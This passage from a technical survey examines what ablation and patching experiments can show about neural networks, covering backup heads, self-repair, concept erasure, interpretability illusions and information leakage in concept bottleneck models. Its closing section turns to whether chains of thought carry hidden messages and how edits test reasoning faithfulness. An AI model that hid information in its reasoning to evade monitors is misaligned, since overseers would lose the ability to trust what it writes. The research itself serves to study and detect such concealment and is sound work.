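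Backups are hard to find in the intact model. Suppose a main head contributes 3 to the logit difference, and a backup contributes whatever is missing from 3. While the main head works, the backup contributes 0, like a head that has nothing to do with the task. *Conditional Co-Ablation* proves that no score based on such intact-model measurements of single components can always distinguish backups from irrelevant heads. It therefore ablates each head twice, once in the intact model and once with the name movers already ablated, and ranks heads by how much their effect grows.

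On its prompts, removing the name movers lowered the logit difference from 2.57 to 2.29, while the direct contribution of the eight known backups rose from 0.57 to 1.68. Removing the name movers and backups together did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of the two separate removals. The new ranking placed a known backup above a randomly chosen other head 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best intact-model score. When the researchers instead removed three other heads at a similar depth, whose removal did similar damage, the figure dropped to 40%, so the ranking depends on which heads are missing and not just on how much damage the removal does.

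They also removed the name movers while holding the backups at their normal outputs. The logit difference fell by a further 0.57, which confirms that the backups account for part of the repair. That is only about half of the 1.11 the backups had added, so other components may have compensated in turn.

### Later layers make up the loss

Similar compensation occurs in larger models and on other tasks. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) studied Chinchilla 7B on 1,209 factual prompts and measured each layer's importance in two ways. The *direct effect* is how much the layer's own output raises the logit of the model's preferred answer, with everything else held fixed. The *total effect* is how much that logit changes when they ablate the layer and let later layers respond.

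For most layers and prompts, the total effect of an ablation was smaller than the layer's direct effect, even though an ablation can also break whatever depends on the layer. After an attention layer was removed, a later attention layer often raised the same answer's logit more than before, which is why the effect is named after the Hydra, the monster that grows new heads. Late MLP layers that normally lower the leading answer's logit also lowered it less. In the middle of the network, the two responses together restored about 70% of the lost logit.

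Wang and colleagues had guessed that backup heads come from dropout, which trains a network to cope with missing parts. DeepMind trained this Chinchilla model without dropout, so dropout can't be the whole explanation.

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, moved from whole layers to single heads, and from factual prompts to ordinary training text. They define

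$$\text{self-repair}=\Delta\text{logit}-\Delta\text{DE}$$

where $\Delta\text{DE}$ is the change in the head's direct effect. If a head adds 0.5 to the right token's logit and ablating it lowers that logit by only 0.2, the self-repair is $-0.2-(-0.5)=0.3$. Many later heads in several model families showed self-repair on average, but the amount varied enormously from token to token. Sometimes the later components overcompensated, and removing a helpful head improved the prediction.

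Part of this repair doesn't involve any component taking over. Consider a head in the last layer of a model whose attention and MLP run in parallel, so that only the final normalisation comes after it. If the normalisation divides by $S$ in the intact run and by $S'$ in the ablated one, then

$$\Delta\text{logit}=\left(\frac{S}{S'}-1\right)\text{logit}+\frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta\text{DE}$$

Suppose the right token has a logit of 15, of which this head supplies 0.5, and the ablation shrinks the stream so that $S/S'=1.02$. The first term is $0.02\cdot 15=0.30$ and the second is $1.02\cdot(-0.5)=-0.51$. The logit falls by only 0.21, so a 2% change in the divisor hides more than half of the head's contribution.

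How often ablation shrinks the normalisation divisor depends on the replacement value. For one head in a small Pythia model, on the tokens where it helped most, the divisor shrank 91% of the time with resampled activations, 99% with the mean and 100% with zero. Rushing and Nanda estimate that normalisation offsets around 30% of a head's direct effect on average. They treat this as a rough indication because the ratios on individual tokens were so extreme that they had to cap them at 0 and 100%.

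Normalisation and backup heads both make the ablated head look unimportant, but only the backup heads supply the name again. Normalisation amplifies the support that other components were already giving. An experimenter can rule out this effect by reusing the normalisation divisors from the intact run. When *Conditional Co-Ablation* did this, its success at finding the known backups rose from 94% to 98%, so the rescaling had been obscuring the backups rather than creating them.

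Rushing and Nanda also traced some of the repair to individual neurons that normally cancel part of a head's output. If a head writes 1 and a later neuron responds by writing −0.7, the net contribution is 0.3. Ablating the head also removes the neuron's response, so the measured loss is 0.3, although the head wrote 1. For one head in Llama-7B, the most responsive neuron in the last layer offset at least a tenth of the head's direct effect in over 40% of cases.

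### A reserve, or a brake coming off?

These neurons are a reason to doubt that the network is repairing anything. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) argues that the compensating components oppose the main signal all the time, and that an ablation only removes what they were opposing.

To test this, they adjusted the main signal gradually. Four language models had to judge statements true or false, and each statement had a twin with the opposite answer. In each model, one or two neurons carried about half of the verdict. The researchers set these neurons to a "dose" $\lambda$, where $\lambda=1$ is the normal activation, $\lambda=-1$ is the activation from the twin, and $\lambda=0$ is halfway between. A reserve component that switches on after a failure should stay flat at first and then jump. A component that always opposes the signal should respond in proportion,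 so that its contribution to the verdict is a straight line:

$$E(\lambda)=\text{own}+\gamma\lambda$$

Of the 81 later components that the main neurons could influence, 68 had a slope $\gamma$ reliably different from zero. The slope was negative for 52 of these, which means that their support for the verdict rose as the main signal fell. Lines fitted at three doses also predicted the results at two doses in between, with an $R^2$ of 0.65 to 0.91 depending on the model. In GPT-2 small's indirect-object circuit, seven of the ten heads that the intervention could reach followed such a line, all with negative slopes.

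The dose scale also shows how little control the usual ablations give. Suppose a neuron's activation is 6 on a true statement and 4 on its false twin. Each value is one unit from the midpoint of 5, so one unit of dose corresponds to one unit of activation. Zeroing the neuron on the true statement gives a dose of −5, which pushes the activation far past its value on the false statement. On the false statement, the neuron's normal signal already points towards "false", so zeroing it gives a dose of +5 and makes the correct signal five times as strong. An experimenter who treats zero as "no signal" will misread both results.

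Other evidence suggests that later layers oppose earlier ones even in undamaged models. Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, compared the outputs of neighbouring layers in such models. In five of seven model families, each layer tended to reverse part of what the previous one had written, with an average cosine similarity of about −0.2. When the researchers scaled a layer's output up or down, the next layer's opposition changed nearly in proportion. When they removed the output entirely, the next layer sometimes wrote in the direction of the missing output. But GPT-2 was one of the two families without this pattern, so the pattern can't explain GPT-2's backup heads.

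The two accounts lead to different readings of a small ablation loss. If a backup component takes over when the head is ablated, the loss understates what the head was doing in the intact model. If a later component was already cancelling most of the head's output, the loss is roughly the head's true net contribution, and the direct effect overstates it.

The evidence for standing opposition is narrow so far. It comes mainly from one task and a single answer token, and Ahmad and colleagues picked components whose weights already pointed at words for truth or falsehood. But some results on backup heads are consistent with standing opposition. The backups weren't dormant as a group, since they contributed 0.57 before any name movers were removed, and their response grew step by step as more were removed.

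Ahmad and colleagues attribute at most 4.5% of the compensation they checked to normalisation, but this figure and the earlier 30% measure different things. Rushing and Nanda inserted activations from unrelated text and expressed the repair as a share of the head's direct effect, whereas Ahmad and colleagues inserted activations from a matched statement, which needn't shrink the residual stream.

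### Deleting a direction without deleting the concept

Sometimes an experimenter wants to remove a concept and leave the rest of the activation alone. The simplest method finds a direction $v$ of length 1 along which the concept varies and subtracts the activation's component in that direction:

$$h' = h-(v\cdot h)\,v$$

In Li and Janson's terms this is a partial ablation, because everything perpendicular to $v$ still depends on the prompt. More careful methods edit the activations until their average is the same whether or not the concept is present. This guarantees that no one can recover the concept with a *linear* decoder, which multiplies each number in the activation by a weight and adds up the results.

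To see why, let $z$ be the concept, $\mu$ the shared average, and $\ell$ any convex loss, such as log loss. For a decoder with weights $w$ and offset $b$, Jensen's inequality gives

$$\mathbb{E}[\ell(w\cdot h'+b,\,z)]\;\geq\;\sum_z P(z)\,\ell(w\cdot\mu+b,\,z)$$

The right-hand side is the loss from always making the same prediction, so no linear decoder can have a lower expected loss than a constant guess.

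The guarantee doesn't extend to nonlinear decoders. Suppose that, after the erasure, one number in the activation is always 0 when a sentence's subject is singular, and is +1 or −1 with equal probability when the subject is plural. The average is 0 in both cases, so a linear decoder trained in the usual way learns nothing. But the number's absolute value gives the right answer every time. If singular and plural are equally common, the activation still contains the full bit of information about whether the subject is singular or plural.

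A transformer can use that bit, because its MLPs are nonlinear. With the common activation function $\text{ReLU}(x)=\max(0,x)$, two neurons are enough:

$$|x|=\text{ReLU}(x)+\text{ReLU}(-x)$$

After an erasure, information about whether the subject is plural can still pass through the next MLP, even if a linear decoder finds none. An experimenter who sees the right verb in the output might then wrongly conclude that the model doesn't use that information.

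A stronger erasure method helps only against the decoders it was built for. Ravfogel and colleagues (2022), in *Kernelized Concept Erasure*, extended erasure to some kinds of nonlinear decoder and found that this did not protect against other kinds. If a decoder can still recover the concept, the erasure was incomplete, but the model may not use the information that remains.

### A patch that opens its own path

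In each case so far, a signal survived an intervention that should have stopped it. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, describe the reverse: a patch steers the output as intended, but through a direction the model doesn't use for the task.

They study patches that change an activation along one direction only. Let $v$ be a direction of length 1, and let $p_A$ and $p_B$ be the components along it on prompts A and B. Patching from A into B gives

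$$h_B^{\text{patched}}=h_B+(p_A-p_B)\,v$$

If $v$ encodes a feature, such as which name comes first, the patch should make the model treat prompt B as if it had A's value of that feature. Makelov and colleagues show that the patch can have the same effect when $v$ mixes two unrelated directions, one that differs between the prompts but has no influence on the output and another that could influence the output but is the same on both prompts.

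A component with just two numbers is enough to show this. Later layers ignore the first number and read the second, with a positive value favouring A's answer and a negative value favouring B's. The activations are

$$h_A=(1,0),\qquad h_B=(-1,0)$$

The second number is 0 on both prompts, so this component has no effect on the choice, and replacing the whole of $h_B$ with $h_A$ changes nothing. Now patch only along the diagonal, $v=(1,1)/\sqrt2$. The components are $p_A=1/\sqrt2$ and $p_B=-1/\sqrt2$, which differ by $\sqrt2$, so

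$$h_B^{\text{patched}}=(-1,0)+\sqrt2\cdot\frac{(1,1)}{\sqrt2}=(0,1)$$

The second number is now 1, and the output moves towards A's answer. A patch in the other direction gives $(0,-1)$ and moves the output towards B's. The difference between the prompts came from a number that can't affect later layers, and the patch transferred it to one that can. This can mislead the experimenter into thinking that the model stores the feature along the diagonal.

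Real MLP layers have many dimensions that could allow this. In GPT-2 small, the 3,072 neurons of an MLP layer write to a stream of 768 numbers, so at least 2,304 dimensions of the neurons' activations have no effect on what the layer writes. *Distributed alignment search* can also find the misleading diagonals automatically, because it uses gradient descent to look for a direction along which patching has the desired effect, and both genuine and misleading directions satisfy that objective. On the indirect-object task, it found a direction in one MLP layer that seemed to encode the position of the names, although that layer plays a negligible role according to Wang and colleagues' analysis.

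Makelov and colleagues also found a direction for the same positional information where the circuit analysis predicts it, and confirmed its role with further experiments on the mechanism. They argue that patches on the residual stream are less prone to the illusion than patches inside MLPs. Their account also helps explain why fact editing can change a model's answer even when the edited layer doesn't appear to store the fact. The edit can work by activating a dormant direction.

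Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, argue that this definition of an illusion is too broad. They show that intuitive and desirable explanations can also meet it, so a test based on it could reject explanations that Makelov and colleagues consider sound. They attribute the illusions found in practice to how Makelov and colleagues trained and evaluated their directions.

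Part of the disagreement is about how to describe the same numbers. We can also measure the two-number component along the diagonal $v$ and the perpendicular $w=(1,-1)/\sqrt2$. Both readings are 0.71 on prompt A and −0.71 on prompt B. Later layers respond to the difference between the readings, which is zero on both prompts. On this description, the component represents the feature twice, the two copies cancel, and the patch changed only one of them. Makelov and colleagues note that the two descriptions are equivalent. They doubt that all such pairs of copies are genuine, because their argument implies that nearly every MLP layer between two communicating components would contain one.

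On either description, the component as a whole doesn't affect which answer the unpatched model chooses. The experiment therefore supports the claim that the direction can steer the output, but not the claim that the model gets its answer from that direction. Ahmad and colleagues still described the dormant-pathway claim as contested in October 2026.

### When the map does the computing

Distributed alignment search also tests larger hypotheses, namely that a network implements a particular algorithm. The experimenter writes down the algorithm's variables and looks for the part of the activation that corresponds to each. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) describes the usual score, interchange intervention accuracy. For the indirect-object task it works roughly like this:

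1. Choose a variable, such as the position of the repeated name.
2. Take two prompts and give the algorithm the first prompt, but with the variable's value from the second. Record its answer.
3. Run the network on the first prompt, but replace the matching part of the activation with its value on the second.
4. Repeat for many pairs, and measure how often the network's answer agrees with the algorithm's.

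The "matching part" depends on a map between activations and variables. Distributed alignment search learns a rotation, so each variable corresponds to one or more directions. But matching a network to an algorithm doesn't require the map to be so simple, and a concept stored like the absolute value above would need a nonlinear one.

*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter et al., 2025) proves that, under fairly mild assumptions, any network can be matched to any algorithm if the map between them can be as complex as the experimenter likes.

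Suppose the network produces a different activation for every prompt. The map can then act as a lookup table, labeling each activation with the values the algorithm's variables have on that prompt, even if the network never computes them. After the swap, the map has to turn the new values back into an activation, and it can choose one that happens to make the remaining layers produce the algorithm's answer. The map can therefore produce perfect agreement even if the network doesn't implement the algorithm. In their experiments, such maps scored 100% on the indirect-object task even with untrained language models.

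Restricting the map to rotations makes this much harder, though the two-number example shows that even a single direction can mislead if a search chose it for its effect. The restriction also rules out any variable that the network stores nonlinearly. Sutter and colleagues call this a dilemma because they see no principled way to decide how complex a map to allow. A high score therefore means little unless the experimenter also says how powerful the map was and why we should expect the network to store information in a form that such a map can read.

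### What patching one site at a time can't detect

Most patching studies change one component at a time. Kadu, Kalyanasundaram and Krishnan (2026), in *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?*, worked out which explanations such experiments can't distinguish, however many prompts the experimenter uses.

Take two heads, A and B, where A's output feeds into B. Summarise their outputs by one number each, $a$ and $b$. An explanation is then a function of $a$ and $b$ that predicts the logit difference. Kadu and colleagues consider every polynomial in which the powers add up to at most three. These are the weighted sums of ten terms:

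$$1,\; a,\; b,\; a^2,\; ab,\; b^2,\; a^3,\; a^2b,\; ab^2,\; b^3$$

This is the *cubic class*, and it has ten dimensions, one for each weight.

Suppose B responds to A along a straight line, $b=ma+c$. When the experimenter patches A, B recomputes and the two numbers stay on that line. When the experimenter patches B, A stays at its normal value $a_0$. Every measurement therefore falls on one of two lines, and the product

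$$g=(a-a_0)(b-ma-c)$$

is zero on both. Adding any multiple of $g$ to an explanation leaves all its predictions for these experiments unchanged.

For example, suppose B copies A, so that $b=a$, and both are normally 1. Two possible explanations are $a+b$ and $a+b+5(a-1)(b-a)$. Patching A to 3 also moves B to 3, and both explanations predict 6. Patching B to 3 leaves A at 1, and both predict 4. But if A is set to 3 while B is held at 1, the first explanation predicts 4 and the second predicts −16.

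Within the cubic class, the undetectable differences are the combinations of $g$, $ag$ and $bg$. That is three dimensions out of ten, or 30.0%.

The undetectable share grows with the number of sites. A cubic along one line has four coefficients, and the normal state, which all the lines share, fixes one of them. Patching $k$ sites one at a time therefore determines $1+3k$ dimensions, but the space of cubics in $k$ variables has $\binom{k+3}{3}$. With five sites, that is 16 of 56 dimensions, so 40 (71.4%) are undetectable.

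Two more interventions close the gap. *Clamping* patches A while holding B at its normal output, $b_0$. *Joint patching* sets both outputs at once. The table gives the result for two sites, assuming that B responds to A ($m\neq0$). The middle row follows from the same argument, because only $g\,(b-b_0)$ is zero on all three lines.

| Interventions | States they reach | Undetectable dimensions, out of 10 |
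|---|---|---|
| Each site alone | Two lines | 3 |
| Each site alone, plus clamping | Three lines | 1 |
| Joint patching, four or more values per site | A grid | 0 |

An experimenter who only wants to know whether B's effect stays the same after a change to A needs four runs. Write $Y(u,v)$ for the logit difference when A's output is $u$ and B's is $v$, with 0 standing for the normal output. The contrast

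$$T=Y(u,v)-Y(u,0)-Y(0,v)+Y(0,0)$$

is zero if B's effect doesn't depend on A. In the example above, with both heads set to 3, the second explanation gives $T=6-(-16)-4+2=20$, and the first gives $6-4-4+2=0$.

The percentages apply only to idealised straight-line connections. If the connection between the heads includes a normalisation of the kind Kadu and colleagues analyse, the lowest undetectable term has degree five, which is outside the cubic class. If the connection passes through a softmax or a gate, no polynomial term is undetectable. In 185 runs on GPT-2 small and two Qwen models, single-site patching was never completely blind within the cubic class, but it often gave weak evidence. In 171 of the runs, the interaction predicted from the connection was more than ten times as visible, in mean square, under joint patching as under single-site patching.

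Kadu and colleagues also measured the contrast $T$ in the indirect-object circuit, where four earlier heads steer the name movers away from the repeated name. They tested whether a name mover's effect stays the same when one of these heads changes. In the median run, the effect changed by only 2.62% of its typical size, although the largest change within a run was typically 17.4%. A preregistered repeat on 24 new prompts met both of its criteria for a small contrast. The planned comparison with unrelated heads was inconclusive, so the researchers still regard the result as exploratory.

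This supports adding up effects in that circuit, but it doesn't rule out compensation, because the experiment held the name mover's output fixed and a backup head compensates by changing its own output.

### What a null result and a positive result license

If an ablation leaves the output unchanged, the model can do without the component on those prompts, given how the other components respond to its absence. The component may still contribute in the intact model. If it has a large direct effect on the output but removing it changes the output little, other components may be compensating, and the experimenter can test for this by removing the component together with its likely backups. If the experimenter erased only a linear direction, the result shows only that the model doesn't need the concept in that linear form.

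Compensation may matter less in a first search. Rushing and Nanda argue that a few components usually matter far more than the rest, so a partly compensated one will still stand out. Heimersheim and Nanda make the same point about the Hydra effect, where the 30% of a large contribution that remains is still easy to see. But compensation can be nearly complete, as it was for the name movers, and a search that relies on the effect of ablating each component may then miss the most important ones.

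If a patch changes the output as predicted, the experimenter can conclude that the new activation is enough to cause the change when the other components are in the states they had during the test. To claim that the model normally works this way, the experimenter also needs evidence from the unpatched model. For a single direction, they need to show that the whole component matters on ordinary prompts, and that the patch still works after removing the part of the direction that cannot affect later layers. In the two-number example, this removal leaves the direction $(0,1)$, along which the prompts don't differ, so the effect disappears.

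## Can ablation show that concept scores carry more than their labels say?

Circuits and patches explain a network after it has been built, whereas the concept bottleneck models from the first section are designed to make their reasons readable from the start. One network, the *concept predictor*, scores how likely each named concept is to be present in the image, from 0 to 1. A second, the *label predictor*, names the species from these scores alone. A person can read and correct the scores. For example, if "has a curved beak" scores 0.9 but the beak is plainly straight, the person can set the score to 0 and run the label predictor again.

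The design rests on the assumption that once we know the concepts $c$, the image $x$ adds no information about the label $y$. *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods* (2025) writes this as $y \perp x \mid c$. Where the assumption is false, a model can become more accurate by passing the missing information through the concept scores. A concept score leaks if it contains information about the label, or about other concepts, that the true value of its own concept doesn't contain.

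### How a species fits between 0.91 and 0.93

Suppose the score for "has wings" is 0.91 on every photograph of a crow and 0.93 on every photograph of a raven. A reader takes both numbers to mean that the bird has wings, but the label predictor can use the difference to tell the species apart. *Addressing Leakage in Concept Bottleneck Models* (Havasi, Parbhoo and Doshi-Velez, 2022) describes a variant with two concepts. Cats and dogs both have fur and a tail, but if "fur" scores slightly higher than "tail" for cats and slightly lower for dogs, comparing the two scores shows which animal it is.

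Such a code raises the concept loss very little. Lowering a correct score from 0.93 to 0.91 adds $\ln(0.93/0.91)\approx 0.02$. Knowing which of two equally common species is in the picture lowers the label loss by $\ln 2\approx 0.69$. If both networks train together on the sum of the two losses, the code lowers the total, because the increase in concept loss is about a thirtieth of the decrease in label loss.

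Leaks also occur when nothing in the concept predictor's training rewards them. In *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021) trained a concept predictor to score handwritten digits on "is a 4" and "is a 5", using only images of other digits, so every true concept label was 0. They then froze it and trained a second network to tell odd digits from even ones using the two scores. The second network was right 69% of the time, although the true labels would allow only 50%. The scores reflect how much each image resembles a 4 or a 5, which varies from digit to digit.

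### What rounding removes

Rounding turns both 0.91 and 0.93 into 1, which removes the difference between them but keeps the concept's yes-or-no answer. In Li and Janson's terms, this is a partial ablation, because the rounded score still depends on the image. It is meant to be partial, since only the yes-or-no answer should get through.

The experimenter shouldn't simply feed the rounded scores to the original label predictor. That network learned from fractional scores, and a fall in its accuracy could come from unfamiliar inputs as well as from lost information. Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB*, avoided this by fitting new linear classifiers, one to the exact scores and another to the rounded ones. CUB is the standard dataset for these models, with 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species. They tested a standard concept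 bottleneck model and a concept embedding model (CEM), which gives the label predictor a list of numbers for each concept as well as a score. The last three columns show how often each method named the right species:

| Concept labels used in training | Model | Model's own prediction | From exact scores | From rounded scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One set per image | Standard | 58.2% | 57.2% | 52.1% |
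| One set per image | CEM | 67.5% | 52.2% | 38.8% |
| One set per species | Standard | 72.6% | 69.0% | 68.5% |
| One set per species | CEM | 76.9% | 69.7% | 69.5% |

With per-image labels, the standard model loses 5 points and the CEM loses 13 when their concept scores are rounded. Some of this loss may have nothing to do with smuggled information, because a score of 0.55 may reflect real uncertainty about a blurred beak, and rounding removes that too.

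With per-species labels, rounding the concept scores causes almost no fall in accuracy, but the scores can still carry smuggled information. Most research on CUB gives every photograph of a species the same 112 concept labels, decided by majority vote, and each species has its own combination. Identifying one of 200 species takes at most 7.6 bits, which 112 yes-or-no answers can easily hold. A concept predictor can therefore recognise the species from any cue and output its combination, including "has a red wing" for a bird whose wing is out of view. Rounding doesn't remove this information because the scores already carry it as zeros and ones.

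The models' concept accuracy suggests that they do something like this. Their predictions matched the per-species labels about 95% of the time, but those labels agree with annotators' judgments of the individual photographs only about 82% of the time. A predictor that reported only what each photograph showed would score near 82%.

To measure how much the concepts themselves reveal about a bird's species, Saralajew and colleagues also trained classifiers on the true per-image labels. The best of these identified the species correctly 37.5% of the time, compared with 57.2% for a classifier using the standard model's scores. Rounding measures only the surplus information in the scores' fractions, and it removed just a quarter of this difference. Saralajew and colleagues don't treat 37.5% as a strict ceiling, because each photograph's labels come from a single annotator and contain errors, and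 an image network may pick up real evidence that yes-or-no labels don't capture.

Ablating the image instead of the scores exposes more of the smuggled information. When Saralajew and colleagues limited the network to patches of 33 by 33 pixels, the accuracy of species predictions from its scores fell from 72% to 43%. Much of the species information had therefore come from a wider view. Even with this limit, many scores depended on the wrong part of the bird. Blurring the head lowered the scores of head concepts by 0.755 on a scale from −1 to 1, but blurring any other part lowered the scores of that part's concepts by only 0.135. The head is the best guide to the species, and when concepts are labeled per species, the species determines every concept label.

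### Counting the surplus in bits

An alternative is to compare each score directly with its true label. *CBM-Bench* (2026) uses a measure from 2025 called *concept-to-label leakage*, which for concept $i$ is

$$\text{CTL}_i=\max\left(0,\;\frac{I(\hat c_i;y)}{H(y)}-\frac{I(c_i;y)}{H(y)}\right)$$

where $\hat c_i$ is the score and $c_i$ the true value. It gives the extra share of the label's entropy that the score accounts for. A companion measure, *interconcept leakage*, compares how much two scores reveal about each other, $I(\hat c_i;\hat c_j)$, with how much the true concepts do, $I(c_i;c_j)$.

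These measures can find leaks that accuracy misses, as a small example shows. Let $c_1$ and $c_2$ be independent fair coin flips, and let $y = c_1 \text{ OR } c_2$. The label $y$ is 1 three times out of four, so $H(y)\approx 0.81$ bits, and $c_1$ alone provides 0.31 of those bits, or 38%. Suppose the score for $c_1$ is 0.9 when $c_1$ is 1, and either 0.1 or 0.2 when $c_1$ is 0, depending on $c_2$. The score always rounds to the correct value of $c_1$, yet it determines $y$ completely. Its concept-to-label leakage is $1-0.38=0.62$, and it carries half a bit of information about $c_2$, while the true $c_1$ carries none.

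Rounding removes the leak without changing the best possible accuracy, because the two rounded scores still determine $y$. An experimenter who looked only at accuracy would conclude there was no leak. But before rounding, a label predictor could determine $y$ from the first score alone. If a person then corrected a wrong $c_2$ from 1 to 0, the prediction wouldn't change.

These measures can miss information that scores carry only in combination, because they take scores singly or in pairs. In the example of cats and dogs, suppose "fur" is 0.91 in half the pictures of each animal and 0.93 in the other half, depending on some irrelevant detail. "Tail" gets the same value as "fur" for cats and the other value for dogs. Neither score alone helps predict the animal, and if cats and dogs are equally common, neither helps predict the other score. Both measures are therefore zero, although the two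 scores together always reveal the animal. A linear classifier would miss this code too, so the experimenter would need a nonlinear one.

*Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) uses a control that doesn't depend on guessing how the extra information is encoded. The researchers shuffle the concept labels among the images and retrain the whole model. The labels keep their usual combinations but no longer relate to the images, so if the model still predicts the class, the information can't have come from the concept labels. The researchers also replace the predicted concepts with the true ones and check whether accuracy drops, as it should if the model had relied on something else in the scores. Their own model showed no leak on either test. A "label-free" model, which uses no human concept labels, leaked strongly through its continuous scores.

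### When the information goes around the scores

A model can also have a low leakage score because it doesn't use its concepts to predict the label. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) reports a concept-to-label leakage of 0.052 for a standard model, 0.098 for a CEM and 0.002 for an energy-based design called ECBM. The ECBM's leakage is so low because it predicts the label from the image instead.

The CEM's predictions rely partly on information that its concept scores leave out. With per-image labels, its own predictions were right 67.5% of the time, but a classifier given its exact scores was right only 52.2% of the time. A classifier given its internal lists of numbers reached 68.6%, so those lists contained the missing information.

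Debot and Marra (2025), in *Quantifying the Accuracy–Interpretability Trade-Off in Concept-Based Sidechannel Models*, call any such extra input a *side channel*. They perform a total ablation of it by replacing its value with one that is independent of the image, then count how often the model's prediction stays the same. Predictions often changed in models trained only for accuracy. Some of these models relied on the side channel even when adding two handwritten digits, although the concepts determine the sum and the label predictor was flexible enough to compute it from them.

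If ablating the side channel changes the prediction, the model used the side channel, but the side channel may hold no information that the concepts lack. Debot and Marra give the example of a label that is 1 when exactly one of two concepts is present. A linear label predictor can't compute this label from the two concepts alone, but it can if a side channel supplies "the first but not the second" and "the second but not the first". Ablating the side channel then ruins the prediction, although the concepts contained all the information.

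### The case for leaving some of it in

Espinosa Zarlenga (2026) argues in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* that researchers are wrong to treat all leakage as a defect. Concept labels are expensive, and nobody can list in advance every concept that a task will need. A model that must recognise reptiles will do badly if it can use only a list of concepts that omits "scales". The input then holds information about the task label that the concepts lack ($I(Y;X\mid C) > 0$), and a strict bottleneck shuts that information out. Users rarely accept a large loss of accuracy in return for interpretability, so insisting on a strict bottleneck would make these models useless for most real tasks.

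The proposal is to control where the extra information goes. Split each concept's representation into a part $\bar C_i$, which a person's correction overwrites, and a remainder $R_i$, which it leaves alone. Leakage is *benign* if

$$I(Y;R\mid C)\approx I(Y;X\mid C)\quad\text{and}\quad I(Y;\bar C_i\mid R_i,\hat C_{-i})\approx I(Y;C_i\mid C_{-i})$$

where $\hat C_{-i}$ stands for the representations of all the other concepts and $C_{-i}$ for their true values. The first condition requires the remainders to contain whatever the concepts lack. The second requires $\bar C_i$ to contribute what the true concept would, so that correcting it has the proper effect. To encourage this, Espinosa Zarlenga adds a term to the training loss that measures the label predictor's error when all the concepts are set to their true values.

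The main test used only 22 of CUB's 112 concepts. It compared a hybrid model, which had 22 concept scores and 500 unlabelled activations, with an "independent" model, whose label predictor had trained on true concept labels and so could not learn a code.

| | Hybrid | Independent |
|---|---|---|
| Concept scores (area under the ROC curve) | 93.65% | 93.90% |
| Species accuracy | 73.31% | 47.61% |
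| Top five weights per species shared with an independent model | 4.31 | 4.45 |

The area under the ROC curve is the chance that a picture with the concept scores higher than one without it. The 4.45 comes from comparing two independent models with different random starts. So the hybrid gave its largest weights to nearly the same concepts as a model without the leak, even though it could also use 500 other activations. Without the extra loss term, the overlap was only 2.01. The hybrid's accuracy also rose, on average, as a person corrected more of its concepts.

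Espinosa Zarlenga concludes that it is unclear in what sense the hybrid is less interpretable, and that most such complaints about models with incomplete concepts are "unfalsifiable" because they don't define "interpretable". Espinosa Zarlenga concedes that some leaky models barely respond to corrections when the concept list is short, and that leakage may make it easier for a model to rely on spurious cues. Users also can't fully reconstruct a leaky model's reasoning from its scores, but Espinosa Zarlenga argues that the same is true of a model that doesn't leak when its concept list is incomplete.

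This reply doesn't hold for a strict bottleneck. A label predictor that receives only 22 rounded scores will often name the wrong species, but the scores fully account for its prediction. The hybrid, by contrast, often makes predictions that its scores can't account for.

### Present, and misleading for whom?

Both sides agree that the hybrid has surplus information. Espinosa Zarlenga points out that after several corrections, the hybrid is more accurate than the independent model with all its concepts corrected. Ablation can show whether such a surplus exists and, with the controls above, roughly how large it is.

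The three metrics in the hybrid's favour can't do that, because none of them removes the 500 activations. The accuracy of the concept scores doesn't depend on the activations beside them. Comparing the top five weights ignores the rest, and 500 weights of 0.05 add up to 25, while five weights of 2 add up to only 10. As Debot and Marra point out, a model can also respond well to corrections because it uses its concepts heavily, and still get much of its answer from the side channel.

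Whether the surplus makes the explanation misleading depends on what the explanation is for. A radiologist who tells the model that an X-ray shows bone spurs wants a better diagnosis, and a hybrid trained with the extra loss may provide one. The location of the leak matters here, because changing a score from 0.91 to 1 erases any surplus inside it, and Havasi and colleagues warn that a correct intervention can then make the prediction worse. An auditor who has to confirm that a decision rested only on the listed grounds can't accept the hybrid, however well it responds to corrections. A medical researcher may want to learn from the model which symptoms go with a disease, but Mahinpei and colleagues caution that a score for "increased tremors" could predict Parkinson's disease even if tremors didn't correlate with it in the data.

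An experiment can refute a complaint that names such a purpose. Someone who reads a score for wing colour expects it to depend on the wing, so Saralajew and colleagues blurred the relevant part of the bird and measured the effect on a CEM trained on per-species labels. The concept's score fell by 0.034 on average, only 0.017 more than when they blurred a random region, but the predicted species changed in 19.4% of cases. Espinosa Zarlenga counts CEMs among the leaky models that respond well to corrections, both on the full set of 112 concepts and on the short list. This kind of model can therefore mislead people who read its concept scores, even if it is useful to people who supply the concepts themselves.

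## Can editing a text show that it carries a hidden message?

Concept scores can carry surplus information in their decimals, and a text has far more room for it. A paragraph involves hundreds of small choices about words, order and detail, and a second model could learn to draw information from any of them. Researchers can't round a sentence as they would a score, so they edit the text and check whether whatever depends on it still works.

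Some of the best-known tests of this kind examined chains of thought, the reasoning a model writes before it answers. In 2023, Lanham and colleagues edited this reasoning in four ways and checked whether the answers changed. Cutting the reasoning short tests whether the answer needs the later steps, and inserting a mistake tests whether the answer follows from the steps. Paraphrasing tests whether the exact wording matters. Replacing the reasoning with meaningless filler tests whether the model benefits only from the extra computation that more tokens allow. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, recount that the answer often stayed the same after truncation or an inserted mistake, so in those cases it didn't depend on the steps the model had written.

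Models now rely heavily on written reasoning, at least for hard questions. Zhou and May (2026), in *Conceptual Steganography*, had three recent reasoning models answer without it. Accuracy fell by 20 to 33 percentage points on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, and by 28 to 43 points on MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems. These drops aren't directly comparable with the 2023 results, because removing all the reasoning is a harsher edit than cutting off its end. They also don't show whether the answers depend on the plain meaning of the text or on something else in it.

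### From an activation to text and back

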